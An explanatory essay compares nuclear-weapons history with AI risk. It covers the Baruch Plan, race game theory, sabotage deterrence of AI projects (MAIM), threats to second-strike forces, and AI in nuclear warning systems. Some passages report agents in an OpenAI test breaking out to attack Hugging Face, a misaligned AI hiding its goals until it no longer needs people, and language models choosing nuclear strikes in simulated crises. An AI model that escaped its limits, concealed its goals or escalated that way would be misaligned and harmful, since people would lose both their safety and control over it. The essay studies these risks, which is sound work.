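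Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers can't yet make a similar calculation for loss of control. The physicists knew what would have to happen for the atmosphere to burn, could express it as one ratio, and could put an upper limit on the energy gained. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they lose control of a highly advanced system. So far, any such number depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on such systems.

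A more modest argument would be that a particular model isn't capable of doing the harm. For instance, a model that can't copy itself to an outside computer can't escape that way. But when a model fails a test, developers learn only that it failed with the tools and prompts they tried. The results give a lower limit on its abilities, not the upper limit that a safety argument needs. Developers can underestimate a model, as in the OpenAI test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. According to War on the Rocks, the designers thought they had set the agents an impossible task, but the agents found a way to do it.

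### The Baruch Plan

A race can also end by agreement. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would be left defenceless if the arrangement collapsed. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts at the time wrongly believed couldn't be used in a bomb.

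President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls. His version had four terms that the Soviet Union disliked:

- **No veto.** The permanent members of the Security Council could not block punishment of a state that broke the rules.
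- **Certain punishment.** Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- **A survey first.** Inspectors would begin by finding out what nuclear resources the Soviet Union had.
- **Disarmament last.** The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Every state would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy its existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and each state would punish violators under its own laws.

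Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to give up both immediately, after which the United States could still withdraw. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

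Zaidi and Dafoe think that the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. The Americans needed inspections thorough enough to find a secret bomb project, but the Soviet leaders saw such inspections as a threat to their survival. By the middle of 1946 neither government expected success, and both kept talking mainly for propaganda. Many American officials also saw no urgency, because they thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

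An earlier offer might have worked better. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt but Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only thought he had convinced Roosevelt, who came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. The second account fits better with a note Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to that September, which called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. Ord is probably right, though, that telling Stalin would have given away little, since he already knew about the bomb from his spies.

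People who want international limits on AI draw different lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for agreements that make giving it up easier. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single body with a monopoly. Later nuclear controls support this, since the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both required much less of states than the Baruch Plan would have.

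One failed negotiation can't show that a similar one would fail today. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, so any order of steps favoured one of them. Two countries with similar AI systems could take equal steps at the same time. But openness and security could conflict more for AI, because an inspector who sees enough to check a training run may also learn how to copy it.

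### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. It wanted the government to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and to give their orders high priority in defence procurement. Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence that China was running such a race. *Are you really in a race?* warns against assuming a race without good evidence, though a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that China isn't racing.

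A year later President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its "urgency and ambition" to that of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models that speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Unlike the commission's project, this one could be carried out without building a system that rivals people at everything, so an objection to racing for superintelligence may not apply to it.

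Rebecca Gibbons argues in her War on the Rocks essay that people have examined parts of the nuclear analogy too little, including the Manhattan Project framing. She wants to give the US government "space and time" to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which might mean delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself. A programme meant to build advanced AI before anyone else would discourage such measures, since its managers would count every delay as a failure.

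A Manhattan Project for AI would also lack two advantages of the original. The physicists knew what they were trying to build, and the first test showed within seconds that it worked. People disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, and no single test could show that it was safe. The wartime government told the scientists to leave policy alone, which Ord considers a large mistake because they were doing much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean.

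The Manhattan Project's practice of pursuing parallel approaches might be worth copying. Groves had enough money to try several ways of making bomb material at once, and the uranium and plutonium bombs were ready within three days of each other. A government could likewise fund many approaches to controlling AI. Such a Manhattan Project for safety wouldn't require anyone to build a more dangerous system first.

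Advocates of racing also need to say what the winner would gain. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and later the only one with the hydrogen bomb for one to three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as the first true hydrogen bomb. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, came to accept international control in late 1945 partly because the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. By 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

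*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would still have come, several years later and probably to several countries at about the same time. That may be so, but several countries got the bomb even with the project. People who want to race for superintelligence can answer that it would be worth far more than the bomb, because it could do research, run factories and perhaps disarm a rival before the rival caught up. Their case depends on that claim about AI, which the history of the bomb does not support.

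### Whether AI is an arms race at all

According to Hatz, researchers tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* calls the bomb "purely a device of death", a description that doesn't fit an AI system that helps doctors read scans. Americans gained nothing from a better Soviet warhead, but American patients may benefit if a Chinese company uses AI to develop a better drug.

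This is a good objection to the commission's proposal. If most of the benefits of AI can be shared, coming second matters much less than it did in an arms race, and a crash programme is harder to justify. It is a weaker objection to people who worry about haste, because companies also race for patents and customers, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the moon largely for prestige. A company can neglect safety to launch a product a month earlier even if nobody intends to use it as a weapon.

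Hatz also notes that an AI race can include an arms race in military applications. An AI system that finds flaws in software can protect a hospital's computers or break into an enemy's, so a general whose rival had a much better one would still worry, even though most of its uses are civilian.

### A race without a winner

The other common objection is that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. To see when this holds, suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Each scores the outcome from 0, for a catastrophe that destroys both, to 4, for being the only state with the weapon. Each cell lists state A's score first, then state B's.

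| Choices | Ordinary arms race | Nobody can control the weapon | Even chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| Only B races | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An ordinary arms race between two sides, A and B, is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both sides race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

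If nobody can control the weapon, A gets 0 instead of 3 by racing alone. If B races, A gets 0 whatever it does. Racing never helps A, so the dilemma disappears. The objection is correct on these assumptions.

But hardly anyone is sure that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The last column assumes a 50% chance that it would be, which halves every score where at least one state races. A now does better by holding back if B holds back (3 rather than 2), and by racing if B races (1 rather than 0.5). So the two states can stop if they trust each other, but otherwise they will race, even though both would prefer to stop.

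In general, if p is the chance of losing control, racing alone beats joint restraint when

4 × (1 − p) > 3,

which means when p is below 25%. The exact threshold comes from the invented scores, but there will be some threshold for any similar set. Below it, the two states are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

They also have to agree on whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Suppose A's leaders put the chance of losing control at 5% and B's leaders put it at 50%. A expects 3.8 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint, so it races. B then races too, although it thinks the race may well kill everyone. One optimistic government can start the race, much as one determined French laboratory ended Szilard's secrecy. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary so widely that each government could easily find experts to support its view.

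The scores also depend on the assumption that losing to a rival is better than catastrophe. Compton ranked the two the same way in his remark about the Nazis, made during the war against them. A leader who thought defeat was as bad as extinction would race at almost any risk.

Joining a race can also raise the risk for everybody, since each side then has less time for safety. Suppose the chance of losing control is 50% if only B races and 80% if both do. A's expected payoff is then 0.4 from joining and 0.5 from staying out, so it should let B race alone. This is a serious argument against the commission's programme, but it holds only if American restraint would make China more careful.

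If the risk is somewhere in the middle, the most useful thing each government can have is reliable evidence that the other has stopped. Intelligence agencies didn't provide it in 1942, and in 1946 Baruch couldn't get the Soviet Union to accept inspections that might have.

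## Ask whether nuclear deterrence restrains a race for superintelligence

Whether a state should race to build superintelligence depends partly on what the winner could do to the loser. The winner may be able to do much less than advocates of racing expect if the loser has a second-strike capability, so some people think existing nuclear arsenals make an AI catastrophe less likely. Others reply that advanced AI could eliminate that capability, and that a government that expected this might start a war to prevent it.

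### A limit on the winner's power

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued for such a limit in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. They argue that a stronger rival can't safely threaten a country's territory or government as long as that country can answer an attack by destroying the rival's cities. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russians care about most. The United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as rich as North Korea and still can't make it do much against its will.

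If the limit holds for AI too, the reward for racing shrinks. Take again the two states that each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, before allowing for the chance, p, of losing control. A state that raced alone scored 4 and its rival scored 1. Suppose second-strike capabilities cut the winner's score to 3.2 and raise the rival's to 2.5. Racing alone now beats joint restraint only when

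3.2 × (1 − p) > 3,

which means when p is below about 6%, instead of 25%. A state whose rival is racing also does better by staying out (2.5 against 2), so it no longer has to race out of fear. The scores are invented, but any cut in the winner's score lowers the threshold.

A second-strike capability protects only the few countries that have one. A state that led in AI could still coerce most other countries, and some of them would then have a stronger reason to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also don't protect a company's market share, so AI companies would still have the same commercial reasons to hurry.

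### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rival states might also stop a race by threatening the AI project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without bringing on its own destruction. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence endangers every other state. If it keeps control of the system it can dominate them, and if it loses control the system may destroy them all.
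2. Its rivals will find out about the project, because most AI companies are easy to spy on.
3. They can disable the project before it succeeds.
4. The state expects this, so it doesn't try to get superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with spying. Next, insiders or hackers can secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a racing state could protect itself in time, since a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could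 cost several hundred billion dollars.

MAIM needs data centres to stay vulnerable, much as nuclear deterrence needed each side to stay open to the other's retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences for that reason in 1972, and the agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to let inspectors tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. The inspectors might be AI systems that reveal only whether a site is complying. The standoff would be temporary, giving states time to find a safer way to develop AI.

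MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less closely in the kind of threat it makes. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act beforehand. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't depend on anyone surviving a first strike or proving who attacked.

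MAIM would also let the government most worried about losing control stop a race, because a project fails if any capable rival finds the risk unacceptable. Without MAIM, the government least worried about losing control can start a race.

MAIM is in some tension with the argument that nuclear weapons limit the winner's power. If a state's second-strike forces would still protect it from a superintelligent rival, it has much less reason to risk a war by attacking the rival's data centres. If they wouldn't, it has a strong reason to attack, but then nuclear weapons no longer limit what the winner can do. Loss of control is an exception, because an AI that nobody controls threatens other countries no matter how safe their submarines are.

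### Whether threats of sabotage would work

In 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test, but some officials in Washington still didn't believe the Soviet Union had the bomb. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that there will probably be no equivalent to those filters when someone first deploys superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the inspection plan is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to get inspections but would need inspections to know when to make the threat.

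Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI companies' security is so lax that capable states can already learn a lot. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM still works only if rivals can see well enough to attack the right project at the right time.

Rivals also have to know what to look for. A missile launch is a distinct event, while AI improves in small steps. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two policy researchers, call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because a state can keep advancing without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", when a large population of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone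 could react, and that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. However, a rival might not know that a recursion had begun, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

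Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Stuxnet, the best-known case, was a computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but MIRI says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore a version of the model saved before an attack. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither.

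In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage worked nine times in ten, a state that raced would still have a one-in-ten chance of success, while one that stopped would have none. The threat therefore deters only if a failed attempt leaves a state worse off than never trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a failed attempt would leave it worse off, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, and that the threat could also push it towards less risky methods.

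A saboteur could put more pressure on the racing state by threatening war, but that makes the plan much more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes. The racing state's nuclear weapons would then protect its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might well prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that norms will change once governments understand the stakes. Norms may change, but until they do, the country that fires the first missile will look like the aggressor.

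Delaney later tried to quantify the whole argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The estimates are one person's judgements, and the second depends on how far China would go. The most extreme option he considers is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years.

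Other writers want to make AI projects harder to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Hatz describes an earlier proposal by Baum and colleagues to deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation.

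These proposals are closer to a second-strike capability than MAIM is, because a state that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic. Stronger security would also make it harder for terrorists to steal a model. But a state whose project is safe from sabotage is also freer to race, so resilience reduces the danger only if something else restrains the race.

### How AI could expose hidden weapons

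A second-strike capability depends mainly on weapons that an enemy can't find. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI, together with drones, sensors in space and hacked phones, now lets armed forces track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. Bracken compares this to a car insurer that learns a customer's habits from a phone app. The comparison is imperfect because the customer agrees to be tracked in return for a discount, while a missile crew tries hard to avoid detection.

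Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for a submarine's wake on the surface, and underwater drones could then follow the submarine. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gives several reasons to doubt this would work: the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, most underwater drones can't stay out for long, and a defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers as decoys. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

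Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never tracked them well enough to destroy them all at once.

Missiles on trucks are probably easier to find. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, and AI trained on pictures of them could search satellite images far faster than human analysts. The attacker then has to hit the truck before it moves away. In the 30 minutes a long-range missile needs to arrive, a truck driving at 50 km/h could travel up to 25 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If the missile took 10 minutes, the area would shrink to about 220 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area. Defenders can also hang netting over roads or build decoy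 trucks, neither of which requires advanced AI.

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help, and the hardest to assess. Nobody can test such an attack on the real network without risking discovery. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

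Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, is more sceptical. He argues that some of these problems may be impossible for even extremely advanced AI to compute. AI could also improve deception, for example by feeding fake images into a satellite's data or steering drones that imitate submarines. Winter-Levy doesn't go as far as Geist on the first point, but the second is a strong argument because the side that hides its weapons needs to save only a few of them.

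### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a state has 400 warheads, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 4 | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 33% |

An attacker that improved from 90% to 99% would cut the number of surviving warheads by nine-tenths but would still almost certainly face retaliation. Even at 99.9%, it would have a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city, if the surviving missiles worked and nothing stopped them.

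Experts disagree about how much it matters whether 40 warheads survive or 4. Four thermonuclear warheads exploding over large cities could kill millions of people. Most academic theorists think damage on that scale is enough to deter, so they see little point in destroying 99% of an arsenal instead of 90%. American policy has long been to limit the damage. On that view, losing two cities is far better than losing twenty, and a government that expected to lose only two could make more credible threats. Technical studies can't determine how many cities a leader would risk.

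Missile defence multiplies the effect of the first attack. If 40 of 400 warheads survived the attack and interceptors stopped 90% of them, 4 would get through, the same number as if the attack had destroyed 99% and there were no interceptors.

The assumption of independence matters, because real warheads don't survive one at a time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200, so missing one could leave half the arsenal in the example. One successful trick could also hide many weapons at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled the attacker's AI and 200 warheads survive, and a 95% chance that the attack works 99.9% of the time. The average number of survivors is then

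0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 200 ≈ 10.

Nearly all ten come from the chance that the AI is wrong, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation to check. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system's list of the locations of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

### A gap in AI capabilities

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a successful counterforce attack has been so difficult because of cost rather than physics. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford projects such as fleets of satellites to look for submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles would also let it use much smaller warheads. He thinks this could reduce the deaths from an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which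 might make a government more willing to order one.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a country can always afford to build more missiles than its enemy can stop. If the interceptor cost $100,000, missile defence would have the advantage.

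That would be a hundredfold fall in price, but he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add decoys that cost far less. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending roughly $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale's spending figures also suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and production 31% to 51%. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to make production and parts much cheaper. Pimpale expects it to, because much of the price of parts covers suppliers' design and testing. A sensor that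 measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. Such savings are plausible for some parts, but welding and launch operations still need physical work, and he says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

Even a smaller advantage could matter if a rival responded slowly. If the United States launched hundreds of new satellites, the rival would probably see them and have years to build more missiles. But it might not notice if AI got better at analysing the images and signals that the United States already collects. Winter-Levy considers this kind of improvement more likely to create a sudden opening.

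### Reasons to strike first

A state that expects to lose its second-strike capability has a reason to act before it does. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. It decided against this, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The temptation could be stronger if a government thought it had only months to act, after which its rival would never again have to fear retaliation.

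A nuclear first strike would still be a terrible choice for the weaker state, because its rival could retaliate. It would make sense only if the state's government thought that domination was about as bad as nuclear destruction, or believed that an attack was coming anyway. The state would be more likely to start by sabotaging data centres or satellites. Pimpale warns that such steps help only if the state takes them before its rival has trained the AI systems that give it the advantage.

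States can also protect their weapons in ways that make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving mobile launchers faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. A country could do either because it feared a breakthrough that never came, so a technology could increase the risk of nuclear war even if it can't reliably disarm anyone.

The stronger state also has less reason to strike first if it can't tell decoys from real submarines. The Modern War Institute argues that confusion about the nuclear balance could therefore discourage an attack even as it encourages both sides to build more weapons.

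The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. If AI progress takes years, second-strike capabilities will probably survive, because the attacker needs near-perfect success and the defender has cheap countermeasures. If AI goes from human ability to superintelligence within months, that argument is much weaker. The attacker's own armed forces would still need time to test and adopt whatever the AI invented, but nobody knows how long that would take.

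### Deterring a misaligned AI

Governments can deter one another because each has cities and people to lose and knows where the other's are. A misaligned AI might have copies in many countries, so a government that wanted to destroy it might have to bomb its own data centres and those of its allies, which is hardly a credible threat. The AI might also not care about its own survival, or might have a goal that a nuclear war wouldn't affect.

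An AI that still depended on people for electricity and chips would have a reason to avoid nuclear war, but that might only lead it to hide its goals and wait until it no longer needed people.

Deterrence is more useful earlier, while a government is still deciding whether to build the system. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. Officials who trusted their second-strike forces would have less reason to take that risk, because their country could lose the race and still defend itself. But those forces would give them little reason to wait if they believed a rival's superintelligence would soon find their submarines.

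## Ask how AI could make existing arsenals more dangerous

AI could make nuclear war more likely long before anyone builds a superintelligence, because armed forces already use it in and around the systems involved in the lead-up to a launch. How much it could raise the risk depends on which parts of those systems use AI and how much people rely on it there.

### From warning to launch

In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch and radar then tracks the missiles. Officers judge whether the attack is real. The president, who alone can order a launch, hears their assessment and a list of prepared responses. If the president chooses one, officers send a coded order to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check the code and carry out the order. Other nuclear states arrange this differently, but all of them need some way to detect an attack, assess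 it, decide on a response and carry it out.

| Step | Where AI is in use or could be | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sorting satellite and radar data | False alarms that look convincing | Fewer false alarms |
| Advice | Analysing intelligence, drafting options | Leaders trust a wrong answer | Leaders get better information sooner |
| Decision | Several governments have promised to keep it human | A launch that no leader chose | Hardly any |
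| Transmission | Spotting intruders in the network | A hidden fault blocks or alters an order | Orders get through, including orders to stop |

Public statements give different impressions of how much the US military uses AI in its nuclear forces. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs those forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps interpret large amounts of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). But the defence analysts Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cares more about AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The nuclear use they mention is in cybersecurity. Both accounts can be true, since a command can use AI to analyse data without using it to decide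 whether missiles are coming.

### False alarms and trust in machines

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system would mostly give false alarms. Rethink Priorities' estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia comes to about one in 100,000 on any given day. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Then

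P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

If AI cut false alarms to one in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 9%. Ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, but most officers would never have seen a false alarm and might find one much harder to disbelieve. In a crisis, when the chance of attack that day might be one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would have an even chance of being real.

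If AI halved the rate of false alarms but made leaders three times as likely to act on one, the danger would rise by half. Leaders might become more likely to act because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that leaders under stress are prone to this bias, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

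Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official whose AI system puts the probability of a launch at 94% and can't show how it reached that figure. Petrov could dismiss the warning on his screens in 1983 because he knew how the satellites worked and how they could fail. The official would not know whether the system had accounted for how rare attacks are. The system would also have had to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been no real ones, and past false alarms came from things designers hadn't thought to simulate, such as sunlight on clouds.

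AI could also weaken the practice of checking one source against another, which ended the alarms of 1979 and 1995. If satellites and radar each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, independently, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one AI model interpreted both, and misread both in the same way once in 10,000 days, a falsely confirmed alarm would occur about every 27 years. An essay in War on the Rocks argues more generally that errors can spread through a complex system without anyone noticing, whether or not people remain in charge of the decision.

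Advice can also go wrong by leaving out options. Arms Control Today raises the concern that hurried commanders will choose from lists generated by an algorithm that lack the more creative options. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers leaned towards air strikes on Cuba but settled on a blockade after days of argument.

### Less time and forged evidence

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, says leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. He argues that gliding hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. These weapons use AI-assisted guidance to steer around sensors, so defenders detect them later, even though they are no faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

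This overstates the change for a country with good satellites, because they can see the rocket carrying a glider as soon as it takes off. Such a country mainly loses radar confirmation and the knowledge of where the weapon is going. Soviet engineers were also working on gliding warheads in the 1980s, so AI is not solely responsible for the change. But losing radar confirmation matters a great deal if the satellites are wrong.

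During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people circulated AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite pictures of wrecked airfields. Nazir and Imtiaz write that the fakes spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. They add that a fake doesn't have to convince anyone if it creates enough doubt to make caution look like weakness.

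The crisis ended without nuclear use, and there is no evidence that either government changed its plans because of the clips. A government can quickly check whether its own commander has raised the alert, but the rival government that might react can't. Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and passed them on, so fakes do reach the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

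A conventional strike could cause the same confusion. An Indian officer claimed 94% accuracy for an AI targeting system used in that conflict. If that is right, the system gets about one target in seventeen wrong. Some missiles in the region can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an army could destroy a nuclear missile by mistake and appear to have begun a counterforce attack.

### Ways AI could make arsenals safer

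Some of the worst false alarms came from simple human mistakes, such as the training tape in 1979 and the undelivered notice of Norway's rocket launch in 1995. Software could check whether a training program was running, or compare each launch with a list of announced launches. Neither task needs a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and simpler programs are easier to test.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in a national security journal, describes further uses for AI in planning, in predicting which parts will fail, and in helping people supervise the weapons. These would mostly reduce accidents. AI could also give leaders more time to think. If analysts needed ten minutes to interpret a warning and AI cut that to two, a president could gain eight minutes, unless the armed forces used the faster analysis to prepare a faster launch instead.

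A proposal called "default-to-delay" would settle that choice in advance. When the data looked odd, the system would slow down and ask for more checks instead of speeding up the alert. Nazir and Imtiaz describe this as building in what Petrov did by instinct. The proposal should suit a country with submarines at sea, which loses little by waiting. A government that expected to lose its missiles on the ground would be much more reluctant to accept it.

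### Models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested what five language models, all now long out of date, do when they play national leaders. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each standing for a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations, one with no conflict, for a total of 150 simulations.

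None of the models reliably reduced tensions over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

With GPT-3.5, nuclear actions made up 0.21% of all actions in the runs that began peacefully. The eight countries took nearly 600 actions per run, so each simulated two weeks averaged 1.2 nuclear actions. This rate per action can't be compared directly with the rate per game that most people heard from the next study.

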